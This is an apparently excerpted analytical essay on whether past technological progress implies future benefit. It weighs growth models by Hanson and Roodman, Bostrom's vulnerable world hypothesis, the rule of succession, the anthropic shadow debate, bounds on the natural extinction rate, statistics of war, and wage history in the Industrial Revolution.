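3. Together these two facts explain why progress and better lives have gone together, so the correlation is no further evidence.
4. Growth has physical limits, and it will nearly stop long before humanity's history is over.
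5. After that, people will live at about the same level however fast their ancestors reached it.
6. The known mechanism therefore gives little reason to think that faster progress now will make the very long run better.

Christiano argues that growth has a limit using a calculation from the economist Robin Hanson, which assumes growth at 1 percent of its present rate for 1 percent of the sun's remaining life. If the present rate is about 3 percent a year and the sun has five billion years left, the economy would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>6,500</sup>. The galaxy contains about 10<sup>68</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to be worth vastly more than today's entire civilization. This is a strong reason to think that growth can't last for most of a very long future, though it could continue for many centuries.

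Christiano asks what would have happened if someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The next hundred years would have been much more pleasant, but afterwards the same things would have happened a century early, including the dangers. In his view, people themselves create almost all the problems that could permanently damage humanity's future, so faster progress brings those problems forward at almost the same rate as the means of solving them. He thinks the balance between how fast people create such problems and how fast they solve them matters most in the long run, and that the past link between progress and quality of life is no evidence about that balance.

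Christiano still thinks the original argument is correct about the next 100 years, and perhaps the next 500. He does not predict that the next large increase in power will make life worse.

His first step is also less secure than he suggests. He says the historical record robustly supports the claim that better technology improves life at the time, but the evidence from the adoption of farming until about 1700 mostly doesn't. The mechanism must depend on further conditions, which were present after 1800 and missing for most of history before it. This gives him less reason for confidence about the next few centuries. It also weakens his use of screening off, because an incomplete explanation doesn't entirely replace the correlation, which may still reflect helpful causes that nobody has identified.

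### Objections to Christiano and his answers

In the comments under the essay, one reader objected that progress doesn't affect when asteroids, supervolcanoes or aliens arrive, so a society that has progressed further will be better prepared for them. Christiano put the combined risk from such events at less than 0.01 percent a year. The reader answered that this still adds up to about 10 percent over a thousand years. Christiano replied that the annual risk matters here, not the total. If progress eventually makes people safe from these events, reaching that point a year sooner avoids one year's risk, however long the danger would have lasted. He added that preparing for particular disasters would probably do more good than speeding up progress in general.

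His arithmetic is right, and it shows that faster progress would be an important way to protect the distant future only if the outside dangers were much larger or the dangers people create were much smaller.

The same reader argued that people know how to speed up progress but have little evidence that they can steer it. Christiano answered briefly that efforts to improve institutions and decision-making have worked before and could work again. The difficulty of steering progress matters to anyone deciding what to fund, but it doesn't support the original inference, because it isn't evidence that progress will have good effects.

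Faster progress might also make a society kinder and more competent, and so better able to handle each danger. One reader cited Steven Pinker's work on the decline of violence in support. Christiano grants some evidence for the idea but considers it speculative. To establish it, a historian would have to separate the effects of being rich from those of getting rich quickly, because a society that grows slowly will be just as rich when it reaches the same level of technology.

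Other readers pointed out that if the distant future will be wonderful, reaching it a year sooner adds a year of it, along with the resources of a slightly larger region of space. Christiano agreed that this is a real benefit, but he thinks it adds such a small fraction to the future's value that a slight change in the chance of having a long future would matter more. He noted that with different numbers, arriving sooner could have mattered more.

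### Two models of economic growth

Someone who distrusts causal explanations and relies on the historical record alone still has to decide which past cases are comparable to the new one. This is the reference class problem. For example, an insurer pricing a policy for a 40-year-old diver would charge different prices depending on whether it used the death rate of 40-year-olds or of divers. The history of economic growth poses the same problem, because two models that fit much the same data make very different forecasts.

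*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides history into eras, or modes, in each of which the economy doubled at a steady rate. Hanson used 54 estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce, spanning two million years. The early figures are mostly rough population estimates, which stand in for production on the assumption that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. The table shows his preferred version of the model.

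| Mode | Time for the economy to double | Doublings due to the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The figure for industry is the rate the model approaches once the change from farming is complete. The economy was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that another change of the same relative size would make the world economy double about every two weeks. The timing was much less certain. When he assumed that the industrial mode would add as much growth as one of the two earlier modes, the change should have come in 1976 or 1996. A slightly different assumption gave 2067 or 2075.

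Hanson also checked his method by fitting it to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves, forecast 35-fold economic growth, and the economy grew 37-fold. The version he preferred forecast 22-fold growth. The two versions fit the full record almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, so how well they fit the past was a poor guide to which would forecast better.

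In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman treated all of history since 10,000 BCE as one accelerating process. The percentage growth rate stays the same in exponential growth, but in Roodman's model it rises as the economy gets larger, because a larger economy can put more resources into finding new ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once.

His simplest illustration is an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people double all four inputs. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. People now have four times as much to invest, so they can triple all four inputs in the next generation, and output rises ninefold to 36.

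In the smooth version of such a model, output Y increases by *a*Y<sup>1+*b*</sup> per unit of time, where *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is zero, growth is exponential. If *b* is greater than zero, output becomes infinite at a definite date, and the time remaining is 1 divided by the product of *b* and the current growth rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses a similar long data series, finds values equivalent to a *b* between 0.5 and 0.75. With *b* at 0.5, the output of an economy growing by 1 percent a year would become infinite in 200 years.

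Roodman added random shocks to the model to represent events such as plagues and wars, and ran it 10,000 times. Real history mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. When he started the simulations from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years.

### What a forecast of infinity means

Infinite output is impossible, so Roodman takes the model's prediction of it as a sign that the model stops being accurate at some point beyond the conditions it describes, as classical physics does near the speed of light, because some factor that was safe to ignore begins to matter. One such factor is the time new inventions take to spread, which prevents infinite growth but still allows very fast growth. Natural resources could also matter. When Roodman added a stock of resources that production uses up, the simulated economy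 shot upwards and then collapsed.

Roodman concludes that the human trajectory is unstable. A system that grows faster as it gets larger is unlikely to settle into steady growth, so output might soar, crash or do both in turn. This conclusion is more modest than a prediction of a specific date, and the evidence supports it better.

Forecasts that growth would become infinite have failed before. Roodman recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. The accelerating curve that Hanson fitted for comparison reached infinity in 2004. The predicted date also depends on the historical period used. AI Impacts found that projecting growth from 500 to 1000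 CE gave a date of about 2100, while projecting growth from 1300 to 1950 gave one in the late twentieth century.

Neither model fits all the data. Roodman tested his by fitting it to the data up to each date and forecasting the next figure. The economy of 1820 was larger than in about 95 percent of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high. Three such results in a row suggest that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern, which favours Hanson's model of separate growth modes. But growth since 1990 has been slower than Roodman's model predicts, and nothing like Hanson's next mode has appeared either. AI Impacts concludes that it is unclear whether to project the long acceleration or the recent slowdown.

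Neither model measures well-being, but the choice between them still affects the argument from past progress. If Hanson is right and the next large increase is a change to a new mode, the closest precedents are the adoption of farming and the spread of industry, and only the second clearly improved the average person's life within a few centuries. If the next increase continues the industrial mode, the natural comparison is the last 200 years, which are very encouraging. Roodman models growth as a single process, so his model has no sharp boundary that would separate the good cases from the rest.

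### The case for the outside view

Many forecasters think it is better to judge by past cases than by a story about why the present one is special. They call the first approach the outside view and the second, which is built from the details of the case, the inside view. The idea comes from research on planning. People usually underestimate how long a project will take when they think through its steps, and they do better when they find out how long similar projects took.

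The outside view of progress has much in its favour. People in every period have known more about their own problems than about anyone else's, so they could always find reasons to think their situation was new. A clever person can produce such reasons for almost any conclusion, and often nobody can test them until it is too late. Past warnings that turned out wrong might even serve as a reference class for judging new ones. The record also includes the effects of causes that nobody understood. If new wealth tends to make people better at noticing hazards, for example, the historical results already reflect this, while a forecaster who reasons from known mechanisms may leave it out. Projection can also be right for a long time before it fails, as it was for Russell's chicken, which correctly expected to be fed every day until the day the farmer killed it.

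Hanson defends the use of past patterns in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He says it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". His own forecast shows that the outside view can predict dramatic change. He extends a pattern from past cases and forecasts a world economy that doubles every week to every month, probably because machines take over most human mental work.

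The outside view, which predicts a case from similar past cases, works best for things like building projects, where there are many such cases and people mostly agree on which ones are similar. Very large increases in human power have few precedents, and people disagree about which ones are similar. Someone who groups the next increase with vaccines and electricity will expect it to do good, while someone who groups it with early farming will be much less confident. Each has to justify the grouping with some belief about causes, which the outside view was supposed to avoid.

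The past record is still of some use. A forecaster can start with the widest available set of past cases and depart from it only for specific reasons that other people can check. Measurements showing that a harm is growing faster than the benefits would be a good enough reason, but a story about why the present is unique would not.

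## What survival so far does and does not show

People have used inventions to destroy one another's civilizations, but no invention seems to have destroyed the civilization that produced it. Defenders of the argument from past progress can say that if people have developed thousands of technologies without ruining themselves, they will probably survive the next ones too.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom considers the overall effect of the balls drawn so far "overwhelmingly positive", but he thinks people have avoided a black ball because they have "just been lucky", not because they were careful or wise. He adds that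 nobody can un-invent a technology, so people could not put a black ball back if they drew one.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated precisely, it is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they have first moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is roughly how the world is organized now, and it has three features:

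- States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

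Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Most people could survive a catastrophe that meets this definition.

Bostrom describes four ways a technology could be a black ball. It could let small groups cause mass destruction. It could give powerful states a strong reason to attack, for example by allowing whoever strikes first to escape retaliation. It could tempt millions of people into slightly harmful actions that add up to a disaster, as burning fossil fuels might have done if the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases. Or it could carry a danger that its inventors overlook.

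He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't imply that civilization is doomed, since people might strengthen policing and global governance in time.

### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Bostrom supports his claim about luck by asking what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which made nuclear weapons conceivable. Later research showed that building one requires materials that are very difficult and expensive to produce.

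In the story, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret, as he did in reality. But he can't persuade other physicists to stay silent without telling them why, and ordinary scientific progress soon allows any capable student to work out the idea. A government could close its physics departments or confiscate the materials, but people in other countries would make the same discovery. Among millions of people able to destroy a city, a few would do it, whether out of hatred, for ransom, because of a delusion or just to see what happened. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance, while in the pessimistic one law and order break down completely.

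This imagined history differs from the real one in one physical fact, how hard it is to make a nuclear weapon. In 1933 nobody knew how hard it would be. When Szilard and Albert Einstein later convinced the American government that such a weapon was possible, the government set out to build one as quickly as it could. Nothing people decided along the way would have protected them if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make.

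Later decisions did help limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Bostrom partly credits treaties for the fact that only nine states have them. But inspectors can enforce such treaties mainly because the materials needed to build the weapons are scarce, so this success also depended on physics.

People may also have been lucky in which calculation physicists got wrong. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, they calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy and no more than 8. It released 15, and the fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation. Perhaps physicists were more careful when the whole world was at stake, but the 1954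 result shows that experts in the same field could be badly wrong about something they had studied closely.

We can't tell from these examples how lucky people were. We can imagine nuclear weapons being easy to make without knowing how likely that was before physicists investigated. And if the urn contains no black balls, people needed no luck to avoid drawing one. To estimate the risk from a safe record, we need a rule for learning from a series of successes.

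### Calculating a risk from a safe record

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the best-known rule of this kind, the rule of succession, in the eighteenth century. Suppose each draw from the urn has the same unknown chance *p* of causing a disaster. Before the first draw, the rule treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The risk after *n* safe draws then follows in four steps.

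1. For a given *p*, the chance that *n* draws are all safe is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1).
2. In the same way, the chance that *n* + *m* draws are all safe is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
3. Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next *m* draws are safe, given that the first *n* were. It is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).
4. The chance of at least one disaster in the next *m* draws is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

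To use the formula, we have to decide what counts as a draw. The table shows the risk over the next century under four choices.

| What counts as a draw | Safe draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | about 1% |
| A year since about 1770 | 250 | 100 | about 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | about 62% |
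| A billion dollars of world output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | about 90% |

The last row assumes that the world economy grows by 2 percent a year. All four rows describe the same history, in which no disaster of this kind has happened.

The results differ so much because, when the numbers are large, the formula depends almost entirely on the ratio of future draws to past ones. Counting days instead of years since 1770 hardly changes the answer, since it multiplies both numbers by 365. But counting output instead of years raises the ratio from 0.4 to nearly 10, because the economy would produce almost ten times as much in the next century as it did in the previous two and a half.

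The argument from past progress is about a large increase in power. If the danger grows with how much people do, a tenfold increase in activity means most of the exposure to danger lies ahead. A driver who has gone 1,000 miles without an accident has some evidence of being safe, but not much about the next 10,000 miles. If people make ten times as many draws in the future as they have so far, the formula gives a risk of about 91 percent.

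None of the four ways of counting is clearly right. Counting years since farming began treats a year in 8000 BCE as equal to a year in the twentieth century, when people invented far more. Counting output probably gives recent years too much weight, because most output repeats what people already know how to make. Output may still be a good measure for dangers that come from using a technology, such as accidents and pollution. For dangers that come from discovery, the best measure would be the number of new inventions, weighted by how different they are from earlier ones, but nobody has a reliable count.

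### How much depends on the starting belief

The rule also starts from a very pessimistic assumption, which hardly anyone would have accepted before looking at the record. With no record at all, it puts the chance of disaster on the first draw at one half and the chance of at least one disaster in the first hundred draws at 99 percent. It implies that disaster is certain eventually if people keep drawing.

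Someone might instead start with a 50 percent chance that the urn contains no black balls, so that *p* is exactly zero, and a 50 percent chance that *p* follows the uniform prior. If *p* is zero, 250 safe draws are certain. Under the uniform prior, the probability of 250 safe draws is only 1 in 251. The record therefore reduces the probability that the urn contains any black balls from 50 percent to about 0.4 percent. Multiplying this by the 28 percent risk from the table gives a risk of about 0.1 percent over the next hundred draws.

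This seems to support the optimist only because the uniform prior puts most of its weight on very high risks, which 250 safe draws easily rule out. Suppose instead that there are either no black balls or a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing one each time. Even with that risk, 250 draws would all be safe about 78 percent of the time, so the safe record is only weak evidence that there are no black balls. The table compares the three starting beliefs after 250 safe draws.

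| Starting belief | Chance that black balls exist, after 250 safe draws | Risk in the next 100 draws | Risk in the next 2,500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | about 100% | 28% | 91% |
| Even odds between no black balls and the uniform prior | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Even odds between no black balls and a risk of 1 in 1,000 per draw | 44% | 4% | 40% |

Survival so far is strong evidence against frequent disasters but weak evidence against rare ones. Someone who was already fairly sure that people can't discover anything so destructive by accident will find the record reassuring, while someone who thought such technologies were rare but real should hardly change their mind. The record doesn't show which of these beliefs to start from.

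Evidence about particular technologies could help. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson writes that he has not yet seen a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen gives more weight to discoveries that few people expected. He calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to develop the capabilities Bostrom describes. Nielsen assumed something like this for most of his life, and he thinks many people who work on technology still do. Nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern every technology that people might ever develop. But Nielsen thinks knowledge of fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons can make one of them more plausible, since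 all three would have been hard to predict before people understood how they worked.

### Why research differs from drawing balls at random

The rule of succession also assumes that people draw at random. Nielsen points out that researchers use what they know to search for particular things. For example, water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that random motion could have tried only a tiny fraction of them in billions of years. This weakens a common optimistic argument that if water could take a form that would freeze the oceans, it would already have done so by chance, and nobody would be here to discuss it. Someone who understood water deeply and wanted to find such a form could look in the right places. Nielsen doesn't think such a form is likely, but he uses the example to argue that dangerous weapons usually come from better understanding and rarely from chance.

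Nielsen illustrates how little warning people might get with an imaginary planet. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its deserts are made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and have no reason to think one possible. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so when their chemists learn enough to make oxygen and a strong spark, a single experiment could set the deserts alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations needed to confirm that the planet would burn. If it would, the inhabitants could have learned almost nothing about the danger from thousands of safe years, because it came from knowledge they had only just acquired.

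Directed search can also make people safer than random drawing would. Most researchers are looking for medicines, materials and profits, and a society that recognizes a danger can try to avoid it. So deliberate search doesn't by itself make the next century more dangerous than the formula suggests. But it does mean that *p* can change as people learn more and their aims change, and then even a long record of survival may be weak evidence about the present risk.

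The urn metaphor also gives each technology a fixed colour, but the harm a technology does depends on what else people have. Nielsen notes that fire is much easier to live with in a society that has fire engines, flame-resistant materials and building laws. Whether a new germ causes a pandemic depends partly on whose immune systems already recognize it. Bostrom admits that the metaphor has important limitations and that a technology can stop being dangerous when someone invents a defence. A technology that looked grey when people drew it could later become black, or the reverse.

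### Whether survivors can trust the record

Survivors may also be poor judges of how dangerous the past was. Survivorship bias is the error of treating those who survived a danger as typical of everyone who faced it. A general who interviews only the soldiers who came home will learn too little about what kills soldiers. Human extinction seems to be an extreme case, since nobody could ever look back and find that it had happened.

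Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people underestimate the risk of the worst catastrophes because only survivors can look back at the record. Their main example is a volcanic eruption large enough to threaten humanity. Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth, each with an even chance of such an eruption over a certain period, and suppose that one in ten populations survives an eruption. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 of the other 500 still have people afterwards. An eruption therefore appears in the past of only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or one in eleven. Survivors who took this as the true rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5.

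If *P* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* the chance of surviving it, estimates based on the historical record understate *P* by a factor of (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in such estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that observers can't find in their past.

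In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this reasoning leaves out the evidence of survival itself. Suppose a population has lived through eleven periods and finds signs of one eruption. It knows that only one eruption in ten is survivable, and it wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

- Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times likelier at the lower rate.
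- Among populations that survive, exactly one past eruption is about four times likelier at the higher rate. Ćirković and colleagues are right about this effect.
- Taken together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 70 to 1.

Someone who got one head in eleven coin flips would have exactly the same evidence about whether the chance of heads was 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. The chance of surviving an eruption cancels out of the calculation, so the survivors can treat the record as ordinary evidence.

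Thomas also explains why the comparison with survivorship bias can mislead. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has died of a heart attack. This is weak evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose them for their age. But if the researcher had randomly picked ten young people who ate the diet and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence that the diet was healthy. Thomas argues that a population's own long survival is informative too, although neither case matches it exactly. He imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would still exist if everyone here had died. She would infer a low rate of disaster from the Earth's long survival, and a human with the same information has no reason to conclude otherwise.

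The dispute isn't over. In an online discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the writer Scott Alexander asked whether its argument relies on the self-indication assumption, a controversial view about how much a person can infer from the fact that they exist. Thomas tries to avoid the issue in the paper by arguing that ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on how many people a coin flip will cause to exist, but he expects some philosophers to disagree with this step. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also rejects the effect, though its author was "extremely uncertain". *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the effect and concludes that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and that a small human action could set it off.

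Thomas's argument seems stronger because it uses all the evidence the survivors have. But the dispute has limited bearing on the argument from past progress. A disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so the absence of such a disaster from the history of technology is ordinary evidence on either view. There isn't much of this evidence, though, because people have had the most dangerous technologies for less than a century.

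### Natural and technological extinction risks

Survival is much better evidence about natural dangers, because people have faced them for as long as the species has existed. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record of survival to estimate an upper limit on the total risk from natural causes, including those nobody has thought of. If the rate of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−μ*t*</sup>. If μ were high, *Homo sapiens* would have been very unlikely to survive for the at least 200,000 years that it has.

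| Length of survival | Annual risk of natural extinction | Chance of surviving so long at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | about 1 in 10 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests that it is below 1 in 870,000. Even the highest of these limits is slightly lower than the 1 in 10,000 a year that Paul Christiano allowed for external dangers, so the evidence supports his view that such dangers are small.

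Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the anthropic shadow could have misled them. Perhaps humans needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, so that anyone able to ask the question would find a long history behind them. In their simplest model, where the ability to study the past arises by chance, this raised their upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. If extinction were frequent, the few populations that lasted long enough to do science would mostly be those that got there unusually fast, and they would find a short history behind them. The correction became large only when they assumed that an early start was virtually impossible. They find that assumption implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe.

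Thomas thinks no correction was needed, so he would accept the original limits. The figures also fit other evidence. A typical mammal species has an extinction rate below two per million years, and species in the human family have typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years.

The method assumes that a danger has stayed constant or declined. Surviving 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes shows that our species can usually survive them, but it shows nothing about nuclear weapons. Those have existed for only 81 years, and a technology invented next year will have no record at all. Applied to those 81 years, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1 in 35 on the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear weapons, at the level of confidence that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural dangers. The actual risk could be much lower than this limit, but survival alone can't rule out rates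 that are well below it and still alarming.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the risks people create are already greater than the natural ones. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, his lower figure would imply a risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. This is a rough illustration, since Kennedy was guessing and nobody knows how many nuclear wars would end in extinction. Killing everyone would also be difficult. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would have to reach people in almost every environment on Earth. But it also predicts that further breakthroughs will make more devastating weapons possible.

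Near misses can be better evidence of past danger than survival alone. Bostrom mentions that historians with access to old military archives have found repeated incidents in which the Cold War seems to have come close to nuclear war, though they disagree about how close. If two worlds both avoided nuclear war but one had many more false alarms, that one was probably in greater danger.

### How long a peace has to last

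The risk of a very large war is easier to study because wars between states happen often and historians have counted the dead. No war since 1945 has approached the scale of the two World Wars. Many people, including Steven Pinker, believe this "long peace" reflects a lasting change in how states behave.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset used data on wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to ask whether it could instead be chance. His later chapter on the same data, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), counts 95 wars, ranging from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to more than 16 million in the Second World War. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, but the gaps varied from zero to 18 years.

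Clauset compared the history of war with "stationary" models, in which the rules that produce wars never change. He traces the idea to Lewis Fry Richardson, an early student of the statistics of war. A stationary model can still produce long quiet periods and very bloody ones, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads six times in a row. Clauset found that the real record, including both the World Wars and the long peace that followed, is consistent with such a model. He concludes that this peace may be much more fragile than its proponents believe.

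Nautilus' interview *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* estimates that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the data alone could show that something had changed. This is less surprising given how rare wars on the scale of the World Wars are. The data contain two in 181 years, or about one every 90 years. If such wars broke out at random at that rate, about 40 percent of them would be followed by a gap of at least 81 years.

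Clauset's result leaves open whether the risk of a great war has fallen, though people sometimes take it to mean that it hasn't. Great wars are so rare that the risk could drop by half and the statistics probably wouldn't show it for generations. His test also uses only the dates of wars and the absolute number of deaths in each. He says a model with information about who fought, where and why might need less time to detect a change.

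Defenders of the long peace therefore need evidence other than its length. They can point to things that changed after 1945, such as trade, international institutions and nuclear deterrence, and look for signs that these prevented particular wars. Such evidence could justify confidence long before another century has passed, but only while those causes remain in place.

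## Why industrial progress helped people, and whether the causes will last

Economists and historians can partly explain why industrial progress made people healthier and richer. Most people in 1800 were short of food, clean water and effective medicine, so new wealth met urgent needs. People had to run the machines, which kept human work valuable. Employers and governments depended on these workers, who could therefore demand a share of the gains. Known causes are a better guide than a trend alone, so a forecast about the next large increase in power should depend on whether these conditions will last.

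### What people still need

A poor family spends extra income on food or a doctor, while a rich one may spend it on a slightly better car. Economists often represent this with the formula W = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub>(Y), where W is well-being, Y is income, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each tenfold rise in income adds the same amount, *b*, to well-being, whatever the starting income. The table sets *b* at 1.

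| Starting income | Gain from a tenfold rise | Gain from an extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | 0.30 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 0.04 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 0.004 |

The happiness surveys fit this curve well. Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, reports a correlation of roughly 0.8 between a country's average life satisfaction and the logarithm of its income per person. She finds no income at which the gains clearly stop, though she doesn't rule one out. These are mostly comparisons between people or countries at a single point in time, so they don't settle the dispute over the Easterlin paradox.

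If the formula is right, another tenfold rise in everyone's income would do as much good as the last one, which supports the argument from past progress. But an extra $1,000 would also do about 70 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 as for someone living on $100,000. An economy could therefore grow enormously and add little well-being if most of the new income went to people who were already rich.

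The formula also implies that people have more to lose as they get richer. Suppose a project will either multiply everyone's income by ten or reduce it to $1,000. For a society at $10,000, the possible gain and loss are equal in value, so the project is worth trying if the chance of failure is below one half. At $100,000, a tenfold rise is worth just as much as before, but the loss is twice as large, so the chance of failure has to be below one third.

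Some of the largest past gains can't happen again. Child deaths in rich countries, for example, are already so rare that they can't fall as far as they have since 1800. Other large gains are still possible. Hundreds of millions of people still live in extreme poverty, and the next increase in power could do for them what earlier ones did for people in Britain or Japan. In rich countries, most deaths now come from diseases of old age, such as cancer, heart disease and dementia. A treatment that slowed ageing could delay many of these diseases at once, but none is available today, even to the rich.

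Matt Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation, tried to judge from his own life how much progress still helps people who start out well off. In the roughly forty years since he was born, US income per person almost doubled and life expectancy rose by at least 3 percent. He estimates that remote work and online shopping save him about 15 days a year, and he has friends and relatives who would probably have died if they had had only the medicine of his childhood. He concludes that technology has made his life much better, but says of the extra income that "everything is a bit nicer". That gain is real but much smaller than seeing most of one's children survive. He admits that his evidence is the experience of one fortunate person.

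More income also doesn't reliably give people a sense of purpose. Stevenson cites a survey of 132 countries in which people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for religion, so wealth probably doesn't reduce people's sense of meaning, but it doesn't seem to add much either. Americans have also become less likely to call themselves very happy since the early 1990s, while average income has risen. Stevenson thinks this may be partly because the gains went mostly to people at the top. She also points out that time spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020.

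### Machines that needed people to run them

For thousands of years, people have invented substitutes for human muscle without making human work worthless. In *What would "peak human" look like?*, the economist Brad DeLong attributes this to each substitute needing something to control it. A horse needed a driver, a loom needed a weaver and a factory needed people to keep its machines on course. Human brains were far better at this than anything else available, so although machines lowered the value of human strength and dexterity, they raised the value of human minds by more.

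DeLong's explanation fits the long run better than the first decades of British industry. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared growth in output per worker with growth in real wages, which are wages adjusted for the cost of living.

| Period in Britain | Rise in output per worker | Rise in the average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Over the 120 years, output per worker rose about 2.8 times and wages about 2.5 times, so wages eventually grew nearly as much as output. But between 1800 and 1830, when the famous inventions were spreading, the average real wage did not grow. Allen named this pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, around the time the pause was ending.

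Allen thinks the delay was part of how the economy grew. The new technology required a lot of capital, such as machinery and buildings, and capital was scarce, so the owners of capital could earn high returns. The profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth, and the share of national income going to profits rose from 20 percent to over 40. The owners saved much of this income and invested it in more capital. By about 1850 there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, and from then on wages rose along with output.

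Other historians blame bad luck, such as poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen replies that a simple model with technology, saving and investment reproduces both periods without these events. The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes that there was a pause. He estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth, and concludes that workers were the winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds neither of Clark's data series convincing.

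If Allen is right, the pause ended because workers and machines were more productive together. A weaver with better looms makes more cloth, so once looms were plentiful, employers competed for weavers. More looms would not have raised weavers' pay if the looms could have run themselves. His model therefore does not imply that wages would catch up again if an increase in power removed the need for people to control the machines.

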